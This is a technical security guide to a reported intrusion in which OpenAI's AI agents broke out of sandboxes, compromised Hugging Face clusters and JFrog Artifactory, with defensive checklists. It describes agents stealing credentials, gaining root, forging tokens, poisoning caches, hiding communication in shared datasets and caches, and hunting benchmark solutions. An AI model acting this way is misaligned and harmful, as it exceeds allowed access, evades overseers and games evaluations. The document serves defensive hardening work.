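The HDF Group's statement that there was "no HDF5 memory-safety error" referred to the files that exploited external storage. OpenAI describes the over-read as a separate technique, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Heber and Pourmal's case study of Hugging Face deals with the file disclosure, which leaves OpenAI as the only source for the over-read. It is therefore unclear whether the fault lay in the HDF5 library or in the code around it, so operators have no version number to check.

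An error of this kind in HDF5 would hardly be surprising. Heber and Pourmal reviewed the library's past vulnerabilities and found that the code had repeatedly used sizes, counts and positions from a file before validating them. They also found places where the only check seems to be an assertion, a development test that release builds may leave out. Whether attackers can exploit those places in supported releases is still unverified.

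Operators of services that open uploaded files need to reassess the severity ratings for such bugs. CVE-2025-6750 is an overflow in HDF5 that a specially constructed file can trigger. Red Hat rates it Low in *CVE-2025-6750* because an attacker would need local access, and expects a crash at worst. The point about local access makes sense for a scientist's laptop, but a service that opens uploads fetches the attacker's file and passes it to the parser automatically.

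A file can also exhaust memory even if the parser has no bugs. An HDF5 file can legitimately declare an array far larger than the data it stores. Keras used to reserve memory for whatever shape a file declared (CVE-2026-0897), so a small file could use up all the memory on a machine. The fix is for the application to check the declared size against a memory limit before reserving anything.

Fixing the parser's own errors falls mainly to the HDF5 maintainers. Heber and Pourmal want them to separate decoding a file from building objects out of it, to do all size arithmetic in one checked place, and to test the parser with large numbers of deliberately malformed files. Meanwhile, operators can install updates and limit what a worker's memory contains. A worker that exits after handling one customer's file has much less data in memory to leak than one that has been running for a week.

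### The order of checks in a safe validator

Suppose a service accepts reference descriptions, but only ones that refer to files in the same upload. Its validator could work as follows, rejecting the upload if any step fails:

```
validate(upload):
    1.  copy the upload to a private, read-only folder, up to a size limit
    2.  parse the description as plain JSON
    3.  require known fields only, each of the expected type
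    4.  reject any text field that contains template syntax
    for each reference:
        5.  require a permitted protocol
        6.  resolve the path to its actual location
        7.  require that location to be inside the private folder
        8.  open the file and keep the handle
        9.  if it is HDF5, list outside references without following
            them, and reject the file if there are any
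        10. require offset and length to be non-negative and to fit
            inside the file
    11. require the total declared size to fit the memory budget
    12. pass the open handles to the loader, with templates and
        plugins switched off
```

Each step makes the next one safe. The size limit comes first because parsing a huge description could itself exhaust memory. Type checks come before value checks because an offset must be a number before the validator can test whether it falls inside the file. The protocol check comes before any work on paths, so that the validator resolves only local references. Otherwise, a general-purpose library might contact a remote server just to find out whether an address exists.

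The code vulnerable to CVE-2026-66007 lacked both steps 6 and 7. Step 8 comes before the size checks so that the validator measures the file the loader will actually read.

The private copy and the open handles keep the loader from reading a file that someone swapped in after the validator approved its path. Heber and Pourmal argue that scanning an HDF5 file in advance is only advisory unless the decision stays attached to the same open handle or to a file that cannot change. They also want the loader to repeat the check whenever it follows a reference, in case the validator missed one.

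Step 4 mostly helps honest dataset authors, who get a clear error message instead of a dataset that fails to load without explanation. Step 12 provides the protection, because a search for template syntax might miss an unusual form, whereas a loader with templates switched off won't evaluate any form. The same approach works for HDF5 plugins, which Heber and Pourmal note that applications can disable with an existing setting.

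To list the references in an HDF5 file in step 9, the validator has to read the file's metadata, normally with the same native library that the loader uses. An attacker could therefore use a malformed file to exploit the validator before the loader opens it. The validator should run in a process that has no credentials, no network access and no access to other customers' files.

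## What a compromised loading worker can reach

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a loader gains the worker's access, so the damage depends on what the worker can do. Converting a dataset requires permission to read one upload and write one result. Workers usually have much more, because developers give them credentials broad enough for every job and the platform they run on adds others automatically. At Hugging Face, flaws in one dataset loader led to a breach of several clusters because of this extra access.

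### The extent of the compromise at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's workers ran on Kubernetes, which manages groups of machines called clusters. Each machine is a node, and a pod is a set of containers that Kubernetes starts together on one node.

OpenAI found that its agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained root access (full control of the operating system) on at least one node, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 44% of the agents' reconstructed actions took place on Saturday, July 11.

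The number of clusters compromised is a better measure of an attacker's reach than the number of workers, because a flaw that works on one worker will probably work on every other worker with the same loader. Reaching another cluster requires credentials that are valid there.

The most serious access described in OpenAI's report was to one connected cluster. The report's summary calls this "administrator-equivalent access", but the detailed account calls it "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access", which would have let the agents inspect the cluster without changing it. They could certainly make changes in another cluster, where they started a privileged pod, which has access to the machine underneath it.

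Elastic relays Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was benchmark solutions in five datasets, much less than these permissions might suggest. The agents were looking for benchmark solutions, but an attacker with other aims could have used the same credentials differently.

### Secrets in environment variables

Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, such as the address of a database. Developers often put passwords and access tokens there because programs in any language can read them. Linux also makes a process's variables available as a file, so an attacker may be able to read them through a loader flaw that allows reading files but not running code.

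By 05:04 UTC on July 11, an agent had posted credentials from a Hugging Face worker on the agents' shared message board, about eleven hours before any agent ran a command on a worker. Another agent later used a dataset-server credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset. The credential therefore worked outside the worker and gave access to data unrelated to the malicious upload.

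Issuing separate credentials for each job limits what a compromised worker can reach. The service that assigns a job creates a credential that can only read that job's upload and write its result, and that expires soon after the job should finish. An attacker who steals the credential by uploading a hostile dataset then gets access to little more than their own dataset.

Operators have to build or buy the service that issues these credentials. Tailscale, which makes the private-network software Hugging Face used, wrote after the intrusion that such systems are "a lot of work to set up and maintain". As an alternative, it suggests a credential-injecting proxy, which adds a credential to each of the worker's requests before passing it on. An attacker on the worker can still misuse the proxy, but the worker holds no credential to steal.

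Tailscale claims that its proxy, if fully deployed, would have kept the agents from reading the 136 keys they found in a production secret store. Tailscale has a commercial interest in this claim, but the reasoning is sound if the keys are stored only in the proxy. The proxy would then need to be protected as well as the secret store should have been.

A flaw that discloses files can expose secrets in both environment variables and ordinary files, so moving secrets from variables to files doesn't solve the problem. To check a worker, a reviewer can list the names of its environment variables and look for long-lived credentials. The reviewer should also confirm that a job's credential fails on a second test dataset and stops working after the job ends.

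Signing keys need stricter treatment because anyone who holds one can create credentials that services accept as genuine. OpenAI reports that an agent used a token forged from Hugging Face's production signing material to download a 731 MB private file. Short token lifetimes don't help once a key is stolen, because the thief can make another token. A data-processing worker should have no way to read a signing key.

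### Cloud credentials from the metadata service

A worker can also obtain credentials that nobody deliberately gave it. The cloud metadata service issues each machine temporary credentials for its assigned role. Unless something blocks the connection to that service, a pod on the machine can request these credentials too.

According to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*, each node in EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, has permissions to connect network interfaces and look up details of its cluster. The node needs these permissions to operate, but pods usually shouldn't inherit them.

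Hugging Face's list of permitted URLs kept the loader from contacting this service, but once the agents could run their own code on a worker, they obtained temporary node credentials from it. A restriction inside the loader applies only to the loader's own requests, so the operator also needs a block outside the worker's control.

AWS gives two ways to block pods' access to the metadata service. Operators can use a network policy that keeps pods from contacting the metadata address, or they can require version 2 of the service and set its response hop limit to 1. In version 2, a program must first request a session token. The hop limit is the maximum number of network steps the response carrying that token can take, and a container with its own network adds a step. With a limit of 1, the response reaches programs on the node but not those in ordinary pods. Pods that use the node's own network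 are an exception, so the operator must restrict those too.

Version 2 of the instance metadata service doesn't protect pods by itself. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns that the hop limit also has to be 1, and recommends the network policy as a second layer. Existing clusters may well have a higher limit. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) said that a limit of 1 didn't work for containerized applications that needed metadata, and announced a configuration that supported them.

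The main drawback of blocking IMDS access is that it breaks legitimate programs that rely on the node's credentials, so those programs need their own roles. In *Blocking IMDS access on Karpenter NodePools*, Nicholas describes two EKS features that give a pod short-lived credentials for its own role: IAM Roles for Service Accounts and the newer EKS Pod Identity, which is simpler to configure. A broad network policy can accidentally block the local address that Pod Identity uses, so operators should test the policy and Pod Identity together.

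The node's role should also be narrow in case an attacker gets past the block. Trend Micro's *EKS Cluster Node Group IAM Role Policies* recommends giving it only two of Amazon's standard policies, one for operating as a worker node and one for reading container images. An operator who does this must grant the network software its permissions separately. Even this minimal role lets an attacker download container images, which is another reason to keep secrets out of them.

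A reviewer can check the block by requesting the metadata address from a test pod with the worker's settings and confirming that the request fails. Datadog also names a free tool that tests for this, the Managed Kubernetes Auditing Toolkit.

### The Kubernetes service-account token

A Kubernetes service account is an identity for software in a cluster. A pod uses a token to prove this identity to the API server, which programs use to inspect and change the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, every pod gets a service account, and Kubernetes places a token for it inside the pod by default.

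A worker that takes jobs from a queue and writes results to a database usually has no reason to contact the API server. The operator can turn off the default token mount by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false on either the service account or the pod. This has almost no downside unless some component depends on the token without the operator knowing, which a test run should reveal. The pod's setting overrides the account's, so a reviewer has to inspect running pods as well as the account.

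Tokens that Kubernetes mounts automatically have limited lifetimes, and Kubernetes revokes them shortly after it deletes the pod. Deleting the pod after each job therefore limits how long a stolen token works. Versions before 1.22 created long-term credentials instead, and administrators can still create tokens that never expire, so the reviewer should search for both.

A worker that needs to identify itself to another service can use a token meant only for that service. Kubernetes gives the example of a two-hour token for a secrets vault, which would be a convenient way for a worker to request its per-job secrets. The API server checks a token's intended audience and would reject this one unless the operator has added the vault to the server's accepted audiences.

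A stolen token grants only the permissions of its account. In one case in OpenAI's report, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on a Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials for the worker's node. The credentials let the agent read records about that node and the worker's pod, but Kubernetes denied its attempts to list more of the cluster or read Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys.

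OpenAI doesn't say which rule stopped the agent. Kubernetes has an authorization mode that limits each node to objects connected with its own pods, which would explain the result.

Permissions were much broader in the main line of the attack, where an agent used a worker's service-account token to read a Secret containing a credential for Hugging Face's cluster access tool. With that credential, the agent could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. The worker had no evident need to read that Secret, and without that permission the agent could not have used the token to get the credential.

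Kubernetes administrators usually set such permissions through roles, which list the actions an account may take on each type of object. A loading worker's role should be empty or nearly so. Four permissions deserve particular suspicion:

- reading Secrets, because they often contain credentials for other systems;
- creating pods, because a new pod can run under a more powerful account in the same namespace (a named division of a cluster);
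- issuing tokens for other accounts, because the worker can then act as those accounts;
- running commands in other pods, because the worker can then use whatever those pods contain.

Writing narrow roles takes time, and a role that is too narrow will break a job when the software needs a new permission. That failure is visible and easy to fix, whereas nobody notices an unnecessary permission until someone abuses it. A reviewer can use Kubernetes to list all the permissions of the worker's account, then require a reason for each one.

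### Network routes to internal systems

Even without a credential, a worker can attack any internal service it can contact. Kubernetes normally lets every pod connect to every other pod. Some internal services require no password because their developers assumed that only trusted programs could reach them.

A default-deny network policy reverses this. The operator blocks all traffic to and from the worker, then permits only the connections it needs, such as those to the job queue and the storage service. If the operator forgets one, often the connection to DNS, jobs will stop running. The cluster's network software must also support these policies, or Kubernetes will accept the policy without anything enforcing it.

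The test has to run from inside the cluster. A reviewer can start a pod with the same labels and settings as the worker and try to reach an internal database, another customer's worker, the API server and a public website. Node scans complement this test. AWS's *Protecting the infrastructure (hosts)* recommends restrictive firewall rules for nodes on public subnets and the use of Amazon Inspector to check for unintended network access to nodes.

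Even a short list of allowed destinations can include one that an attacker can use. The agents exchanged commands and results with the compromised workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face, which a Hugging Face dataset worker has good reason to contact. To prevent this, the operator has to restrict which datasets each job can read and write, for example with per-job credentials.

Network restrictions can also fail if an attacker can join the trusted network. Hugging Face protected its code repositories with a private network, but one of the 136 stolen keys was a reusable key for adding machines to it. According to Tailscale, the agents used that key to enroll 181 nodes. Hugging Face therefore needed to check each user or program accessing the repositories, as well as its network, and should have made the enrollment key short-lived and kept it out of the worker's reach.

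### Admission rules against privileged pods

An attacker who can create pods may try to create one that controls its node. Administrators can add admission rules that make Kubernetes reject requests for pods with dangerous settings. The built-in rules have three levels. The middle level, baseline, forbids privileged containers and access to the node's network, processes and files. The strictest, restricted, also requires programs to run without root privileges.

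Hugging Face deployed stricter admission controls after the intrusion, although it doesn't list the new rules. Such rules would have addressed the privileged pod that the agents created in another cluster. They would not by themselves have prevented the agents from gaining root access on the production node, because the agents did so by entering a privileged workload.

Some storage drivers and monitoring programs need privileged access, so a cluster-wide ban on it would stop them from working. Operators usually exempt these programs by putting them in a separate namespace. The programs still run on the same nodes as the workers, so the workers' accounts must have no permission to run commands inside them or issue tokens for them. Untrusted loading jobs should also have their own nodes, with as few privileged programs as possible, so that an attacker who gains root finds no credentials from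 unrelated services.

A reviewer can test the rules with a server-side dry run, in which Kubernetes evaluates a request for a pod without creating it. Kubernetes should reject a request for a privileged pod in the worker's namespace. The worker's account should also lack permission to change the namespace's labels, because those labels set the level of protection.

### A checklist for a data-processing worker

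The reviewer should run these checks against a production worker or an exact copy, since a configuration file may differ from what is running.

| Question | Check | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the worker hold long-lived secrets? | List the names of its environment variables and inspect its mounted files | It holds only credentials for the current job |
| Do its credentials stop at the current job? | Try one on a second test dataset, then again after the job has ended | Both attempts fail |
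| Can it read a signing key? | Trace where each signing key is stored and which accounts can read it | No worker or node account can |
| Can it obtain the node's cloud credentials? | Request the metadata address from a pod with the worker's settings | The request fails |
| What could the node's cloud role do if stolen? | List the policies attached to the role | It has only what the node needs to operate |
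| Does it have a Kubernetes token? | Inspect the running pod, and search for old tokens that never expire | It has none, or one meant for a single named service |
| What may its service account do? | Ask Kubernetes for the account's full list of permissions | Every entry has a reason, and none covers Secrets, new pods, other accounts' tokens or commands in other pods |
| Which systems can it contact? | Try internal and public destinations from a pod with the same labels | Only listed destinations answer |
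| Can anyone start a privileged pod in its namespace? | Submit one as a server-side dry run | Kubernetes rejects it |
| Which other programs share its node? | List the pods on the node and mark the privileged ones | There are no unrelated services, and the worker's account cannot enter the privileged pods |
| Could the operator revoke everything quickly? | Write down every credential that root on the node would expose | The list is complete and short, and each entry has an owner who can replace it |

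## Package proxies as a way out of the sandbox

Operators deliberately connect the sandbox to a package proxy, which exposes the proxy to the code inside, whereas a dataset worker is exposed to anyone who can upload a file. A flaw in the proxy can let code that is only allowed to install packages gain general network access or take control of a server that other sandboxes rely on.

### How a package proxy serves a request

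Suppose an agent's script asks for one version of a statistics library. The proxy typically handles the request in six steps:

1. It authenticates the caller, usually with a password or token, and checks that this caller may read the repository.
2. It maps the requested name to an upstream registry, whose address an administrator has configured.
3. It fetches the package's metadata and then the package itself, over its own internet connection and with its own credentials for the registry.
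4. It parses the metadata, which lists the package's versions, files and dependencies. Often it also rewrites the download addresses, so that the installer comes back to the proxy for each file.
5. It caches the results under the package's name.
6. It returns them to the caller.

A published package file should never change, but its metadata changes whenever the author releases a new version, so the proxy fetches the metadata again after a set period. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, this period has had to be at least 30 seconds for new repositories since October 2026.

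Every programming language has its own rules for naming packages, describing them and specifying where to download them. Artifactory supports more than twenty package types, so it contains many separate pieces of code for mapping, fetching and parsing. A sandbox that needs only Python packages may still be able to send requests to the code that handles Ruby or Rust packages.

### Requests to destinations the administrator never chose

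In several ecosystems, a package's metadata gives a download address on another server, and the proxy has to contact that server to deliver the package. This makes the proxy harder to secure than one that contacts only a single registry. If the caller can influence the address, server-side request forgery (SSRF) becomes possible.

JFrog published six SSRF advisories for Artifactory in July and August 2026. Two of them, CVE-2026-65924 and CVE-2026-65925, affect repositories for Terraform, a tool for configuring cloud infrastructure, and Cargo, the package manager for Rust. In both cases, Artifactory could request an unintended address and return the response. An attacker learns little from a forged request if the server keeps the reply, but a server that returns it lets code in the sandbox fetch and read content much as a web browser would.

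CVE-2026-65923 is a weakness in how Artifactory validated addresses for Ansible, another configuration tool. JFrog says only that it could cause unintended requests. CVE-2026-70551 affects repositories that fetch source code from version-control systems. A user with permission to read such a repository could replace the origin the administrator had configured, or supply a complete address of their own.

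All four flaws broke the rule that only the administrator chooses where the proxy connects. If metadata supplies an address, the proxy should check it against a list of permitted hosts before connecting, and again after every redirect. JFrog's July release applies a version of this rule to Terraform. JFrog warns that Artifactory may now reject even legitimate external addresses until an administrator allows them. Some downloads will fail after the upgrade, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for the added security.

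JFrog rated the Terraform, Cargo and Ansible flaws Medium, which is defensible where developers already have internet access. In an agent platform, however, the same flaws let an agent escape the sandbox, and they require only the repository read access that the operator gives each agent. The proxy can usually reach internal servers too, so a forged request could go to a database or a cloud metadata service.

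### Tokens that become more powerful when renewed

Artifactory identifies many callers by tokens that contain the caller's identity and permissions. The server signs each token so that it can later detect forgeries. Tokens expire, and a client can exchange an old one for a new one at a refresh endpoint.

CVE-2026-65616 is a flaw in that exchange. Artifactory did not validate signatures correctly during a refresh, so a user without administrator rights could obtain an administrator token. Every other part of the system would then accept the token because its signature was valid.

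In a related flaw, CVE-2026-42016, Artifactory checked a token's signature and issuer but not its scope, which limits what the token permits. A server should verify a token's signature before trusting anything in it, then set the permissions of any new token it issues from its own record of the user, never from what the client submits. This would probably have contained both flaws, because a forged claim to be an administrator would have had no effect on the new token.

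An Artifactory administrator can install plugins written in Groovy, which extend the server and can run commands on it. OpenAI found that its agents had installed such plugins after gaining administrator access. JFrog responded on September 5 with version 7.161.24, which disables remote plugin installation by default. Plugins already on the disk keep working after the upgrade, including any that an attacker installed.

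### Package data that rebuilds objects

Ruby's built-in format for saving objects carries the same danger as Python's pickle. Artifactory, a Java program, handles some Ruby packages through JRuby, a version of Ruby that runs on Java. According to OpenAI, Artifactory's code for handling these packages deserialized a package's nested dependency data without a sandbox and before verifying that doing so was safe.

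The matching advisory appears to be CVE-2026-65617. OpenCVE's *Potential remote code execution on an Artifactory package service container* (2026) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and describes the attacker as a low-privileged user acting "under specific repository conditions". JFrog had fixed another deserialization flaw with a similar precondition in 2022 (CVE-2022-0573), so the company already knew that Artifactory was prone to such flaws.

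As with dataset descriptions, a proxy should parse metadata as plain values and check them before building anything from them. It should also do the parsing in a process that has no access to secrets such as signing keys. At OpenAI, agents that ran code on Artifactory through its metadata parsing obtained the key it used to sign administrator tokens.

### Untrusted content under a trusted name

Cache poisoning lets code in one sandbox affect every later caller that requests the same package name, even after the platform has destroyed the container the attack came from.

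CVE-2026-66384 is a flaw of this kind in Artifactory's cache for container images. OpenAI explains that Artifactory interpreted the same request one way when choosing a cache location and another way when requesting the content from the outside registry. As a result, it could fetch an image from an attacker's repository and store it under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI confirmed that an agent had made this substitution, but found no evidence that any workload had pulled or run the substituted image.

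JFrog rates this flaw Medium and says that an authenticated user may "write data outside the intended Docker cache path". An administrator who read only that description would probably not realize that sandboxed code might replace an image the platform itself runs.

CVE-2026-69105 could let an unauthenticated attacker cause Artifactory to cache untrusted package content. The flaw affects only the 7.161 branch, the newest at the time, in versions before 7.161.16. Upgrading to 7.161.15 in July for the SSRF fixes therefore exposed operators to this flaw until the next release on August 12.

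To prevent such flaws, a proxy should work out a package's identity once and use that result for both the fetch and the cache. It should also check the content against a checksum from the upstream registry before storing it. JFrog also fixed a Critical cache-poisoning flaw in 2024 (CVE-2024-6915), after a researcher at GitHub Security Lab reported it. The workaround then was to turn off anonymous access or remove the anonymous account's "Deploy/Cache" permission. As the permission's name suggests, fetching through a proxy also writes to it.

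### The advisories side by side

Several of these flaws are fixed in the same versions, which JFrog published on July 27: 7.111.18, 7.117.25, 7.125.18, 7.133.27, 7.146.34 and 7.161.15. These appear in the table as "the July versions".

| Flaw | Precondition | Effect | First fixed in | Rule it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65924 (SSRF, Terraform) | A remote Terraform repository | Artifactory requests any address and returns the reply | July versions | Only the administrator chooses destinations |
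| CVE-2026-65925 (SSRF, Cargo) | Read access to a remote Cargo repository | Artifactory requests unintended addresses and returns the reply | July versions | Only the administrator chooses destinations |
| CVE-2026-65923 (SSRF, Ansible) | An Ansible repository | Artifactory sends unintended requests | July versions | Only the administrator chooses destinations |
| CVE-2026-70551 (SSRF, version control) | Read access to an existing remote repository of this type | The caller replaces the configured origin | 7.146.36, 7.161.19 | Only the administrator chooses destinations |
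| CVE-2026-65616 (token validation) | An account without administrator rights | The caller gets a signed administrator token | 7.146.27 | Verify first, and take permissions from the server's records |
| CVE-2026-65617 (unsafe deserialization) | A low-privileged account and certain repository conditions | Possible code execution on a package service | July versions | Parse package data as plain values |
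| CVE-2026-66384 (cache poisoning, images) | An account and certain remote-repository conditions | Artifactory stores an attacker's image under a trusted name | 7.146.35, 7.161.16 | Use one identity for fetch and cache |
| CVE-2026-69105 (cache poisoning, packages) | No account | Artifactory caches untrusted content | 7.161.16 | Verify content before storing it |

Operators who update within an older branch may still be vulnerable. JFrog issued security fixes for its 7.133 branch in late August, but it lists 7.146.27 as the first version without the token flaw and 7.146.35 as the first without the image-cache flaw, and marks all lower-numbered versions as affected. If that is right, the 7.133 version released on August 28 was still vulnerable to both. JFrog may have fixed the older branches without listing them, so operators who can't leave one should ask JFrog. For others, the safe choice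 is to move to a newer branch.

### Which of these flaws OpenAI's agents used

OpenAI's technical report lists only one CVE number, CVE-2026-66384. The token flaw it describes closely matches CVE-2026-65616, since in both a refresh exchanged a token with an invalid signature for a valid administrator token. The Ruby flaw matches CVE-2026-65617 almost as closely, though JFrog's advisory doesn't mention Ruby.

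The SSRF flaws are much harder to match to OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that agents used Artifactory to make requests the sandbox could not make itself, but it does not name the package types involved. Either the Terraform flaw or the Cargo flaw would have given agents the replies they needed. Another candidate is CVE-2026-65618, an SSRF flaw that could expose internal services and cached responses. Operators should treat all of these flaws as possible routes to the internet.

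OpenCVE listed the exploitation status of CVE-2026-65617 as "none" on July 27, two weeks after agents at OpenAI had used what looks like the same flaw. That status doesn't settle whether the flaw had been exploited, because it reflects only what CISA had recorded by then and could easily leave out an attack inside one company's test environment.

Accounts also differ on how many flaws OpenAI found. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* counts at least three advisories that name OpenAI researchers. A ToolsLib post written with AI assistance repeats a list of eight from the news site BleepingComputer. That list omits one of the three (CVE-2026-65618), so the total is at least nine if both sources are correct. For one of the flaws, CVE-2026-65921, MITRE's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026) confirms that the finder worked at OpenAI. Neither list includes the token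 flaw, CVE-2026-65616. The credits show who reported a flaw, not whether an agent exploited it.

JFrog says in its notice for version 7.161.15 that several of the flaws could be chained into a critical attack if anonymous access is on. Anonymous access lets people use Artifactory without an account. It is off by default, and JFrog advises against it in production.

This is less reassuring for an agent platform than for an ordinary company. Most of the flaws in the table need only a low-privileged account, which an agent already has if the platform gives each sandbox a credential. OpenAI's agents used their shared package credential in the attack on the refresh endpoint. Turning off anonymous access is still right, but it only blocks callers without a credential.

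### Forty-three advisories in five weeks

JFrog's table lists 43 Artifactory advisories from July 27 to August 28, 2026. It published 13 on the first day, 25 on August 12, four on August 25 and one on August 28. One was Critical, 17 were High, 23 Medium and two Low. In the twelve months before July 27, JFrog published just one, for a cross-site scripting flaw in the web interface. (JFrog mostly keeps flaws in third-party components on a separate page, JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities*, so they are not part of this comparison.)

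Many of the Artifactory flaws affect every version before the fix, so they had probably been there for a long time. They were found because people and their AI models were looking harder, not because the software suddenly got worse. OpenAI was not the only one looking. Lutra Security's *Potential insecure deserialization in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) records that a researcher working with Anthropic and its model Claude found one of the August flaws. The earlier quiet year now looks like weak evidence that the software was safe.

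Fourteen of the 43 advisories describe missing authorization checks, more than twice as many as describe SSRF. Several of these flaws let users read information about packages in repositories they had no right to see. In most companies that would be a minor leak between departments, but on a platform that tries to keep agents apart, any information that crosses between repositories weakens the separation.

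Sonatype's Nexus Repository, a competitor to Artifactory, has also had serious flaws. One let anyone with an account run code through an injected expression (CVE-2020-10199, fixed in version 3.21.2). Another let callers without an account read the server's system files (CVE-2024-4956, fixed in 3.68.1). These flaws suggest that an operator who switches products will still need the same defences, though two examples are too few to show whether Nexus is safer than Artifactory overall.

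Public registries can also store the wrong content under a trusted name. Vulners' *CVE-2023-40165* describes a flaw in rubygems.org, the main public registry for Ruby, that let attackers permanently replace certain packages that other people had uploaded. The flaw arose because the registry did not sufficiently validate names and version numbers. A proxy that fetched a replaced package would have cached it, even if the proxy's own code had no flaws.

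### The flaw that needed no account, and what came after

The one Critical advisory, CVE-2026-82329, is for an authentication bypass. Under Artifactory's default configuration, an attacker with network access to the server may gain administrator rights without any credential. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026) scores it 9.8 out of 10. Code in a sandbox has network access to the package proxy by design, whereas an attacker would often struggle to reach a server deep inside a company.

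JFrog released fixes for the Artifactory flaw on August 28. On September 1, Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* that attacks had begun within days. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the next day. Bissett (2026) notes in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* that US federal agencies had until September 5 to act.

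The fixed versions are 7.111.21, 7.117.28, 7.125.20, 7.133.29, 7.146.38 and 7.161.20. As a workaround for operators who can't upgrade quickly, JFrog recommends adding their own secret to the keys its services use to register with one another. Branches 7.104 and older are on neither the affected list nor the fixed list. Bissett points out that JFrog supports each branch for only 18 months, so an old branch's absence from the list isn't evidence that it is safe. Support for the 7.111 branch ended on October 23.

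Attackers also combined two of the other flaws. CVE-2026-42018 could give a caller a token for Artifactory's internal anonymous user even when the administrator had disabled anonymous access. The scope flaw, CVE-2026-42016, could turn that weak token into an administrator token. TecnoAndroid's *JFrog Artifactory sotto attacco* reports that the security company Wiz saw several groups do this between August 15 and September 8. In some cases, they had an administrator account in under five minutes. They then installed malicious plugins and a custom backdoor. CISA added both flaws to its catalogue on September 11, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

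Wiz estimated that between 49% and 62% of the Artifactory servers it could reach were vulnerable to at least one of these three flaws. That figure is weak evidence about proxies on private networks, which Wiz could not have reached in the same way. Those servers may well be further behind on updates, since their owners often think of them as protected.

These attacks also make JFrog's July notice less reassuring, because two routes to administrator access, the authentication bypass and the combined token flaws, worked with anonymous access turned off.

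The August releases are no longer enough, because version 7.161.36, released on October 26, fixes several more high-severity flaws. JFrog is withholding their details and CVE numbers until more customers have upgraded. On November 2, it released versions 7.161.40 and 7.173.17 with updates to vulnerable third-party components, including fixes for the HTTP/2 flaw Http2Shell (CVE-2026-111497) and for Go, Python and Java components. JFrog released 7.173.18 the following day and put the detailed notes behind a customer login.

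JFrog's public table of 43 entries therefore does not list everything that needs patching. Operators should track releases rather than advisories and make sure someone on the team has a login to read the full notes.

### Hardening a package proxy

Updates are necessary, but an operator should assume that more flaws remain. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable Artifactory paths it knew about, but by July 9 an agent had reached the internet through others. The measures below limit what an agent can do with an unknown flaw. The section "Isolation that holds when a proxy or loader fails" covers firewalls around the proxy.

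**Serve a frozen snapshot.** The most effective change is to stop fetching packages live. An operator can build a snapshot in the following way:

1. List the packages that the workloads need, with exact versions and checksums, including dependencies.
2. Download them on a separate machine that no sandbox can contact.
3. Compare each file with its checksum and scan it for malware.
4. Copy the result to a server that has no route to the internet and no credentials for any registry.
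5. Give the sandboxes read access to that server, and replace the snapshot on a regular schedule.

If the proxy has no route to the internet, an SSRF flaw can at most reach other internal servers. The server can also be much simpler. Python's standard package index, for instance, works as a set of ordinary web pages, so a basic file server can host it without a token service, plugins or a Ruby package parser.

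A static snapshot also prevents agents in different sandboxes from communicating through a shared cache, because their requests don't change anything on the server. When a proxy fetches packages live, each new request from one sandbox changes the cache, and another sandbox may be able to observe that change. Agents can use these changes to communicate even if their credentials are nominally read-only.

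An agent that requests a package outside the snapshot, such as an unusual or very recent one, will get an error, and security fixes arrive only with the next snapshot. These drawbacks seem small for training and evaluation, where an operator usually knows the tasks in advance. Teams whose agents work on arbitrary customer code may need live fetching for some workloads. They can confine it to a separate proxy and keep their riskiest workloads, such as tests of hacking ability, on the snapshot. Artifactory's offline mode is a weaker substitute for a snapshot, because an agent that exploits a flaw in the server could still use the server's network connection.

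**Each workload should have its own read-only credential.** Like a loading worker's per-job credentials, the token should expire with the run and cover only the repositories the run needs. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) draws this lesson from the incident, noting that agents used a leftover upload credential to create a shared memory. Separate tokens would not have stopped the token flaw, which needed only an ordinary account, but they let an operator see which run is misbehaving and cut it off without disrupting the others.

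**The operator should remove unused package types and plugins.** Five of the six SSRF flaws were tied to a particular type of repository: Terraform, Cargo, Ansible, version control or CocoaPods (a package manager for Apple software). A platform for Python agents needs none of them. According to several advisories, the flaw can be exploited only if a repository of the affected type already exists, so deleting unused repositories removes that precondition. This takes little effort and also works against undiscovered flaws. The operator should also check the server's disk for unused plugins and remove them, because JFrog's new default affects only remote installation.

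If live fetching is unavoidable, the proxy should connect only to registries and download hosts that an administrator has listed. It must check every redirect and every address found in metadata against that list. An attacker who takes over the proxy can bypass its list, so the network should enforce the same list independently. A reviewer can test both controls by publishing a harmless package whose metadata refers to an unlisted server the reviewer controls, then confirming that the server receives no request.

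**Pinning container images by digest** lets a machine refuse a substituted image, even one from a poisoned cache. An image's tag, such as "latest", can point to different content over time, but its digest is a cryptographic hash of the content. A machine that requests an image by digest can hash what it receives and check that the two match. In SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck recommends pinning production images by digest and having Kubernetes verify their signatures before running them.

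Pinning works only if the digest comes from somewhere other than the proxy. An operator who looks it up through a poisoned cache will pin the attacker's image. Lock files offer similar protection for package installers by recording the expected checksum of each dependency.

The platform should also get the images it runs from a different server than the one agents use for packages. In OpenAI's environment, agents had access to the same Artifactory cache that held a trusted image for an evaluation, which is why poisoning that cache was worth attempting. With two servers, a sandbox cannot send requests to the one that supplies its platform.

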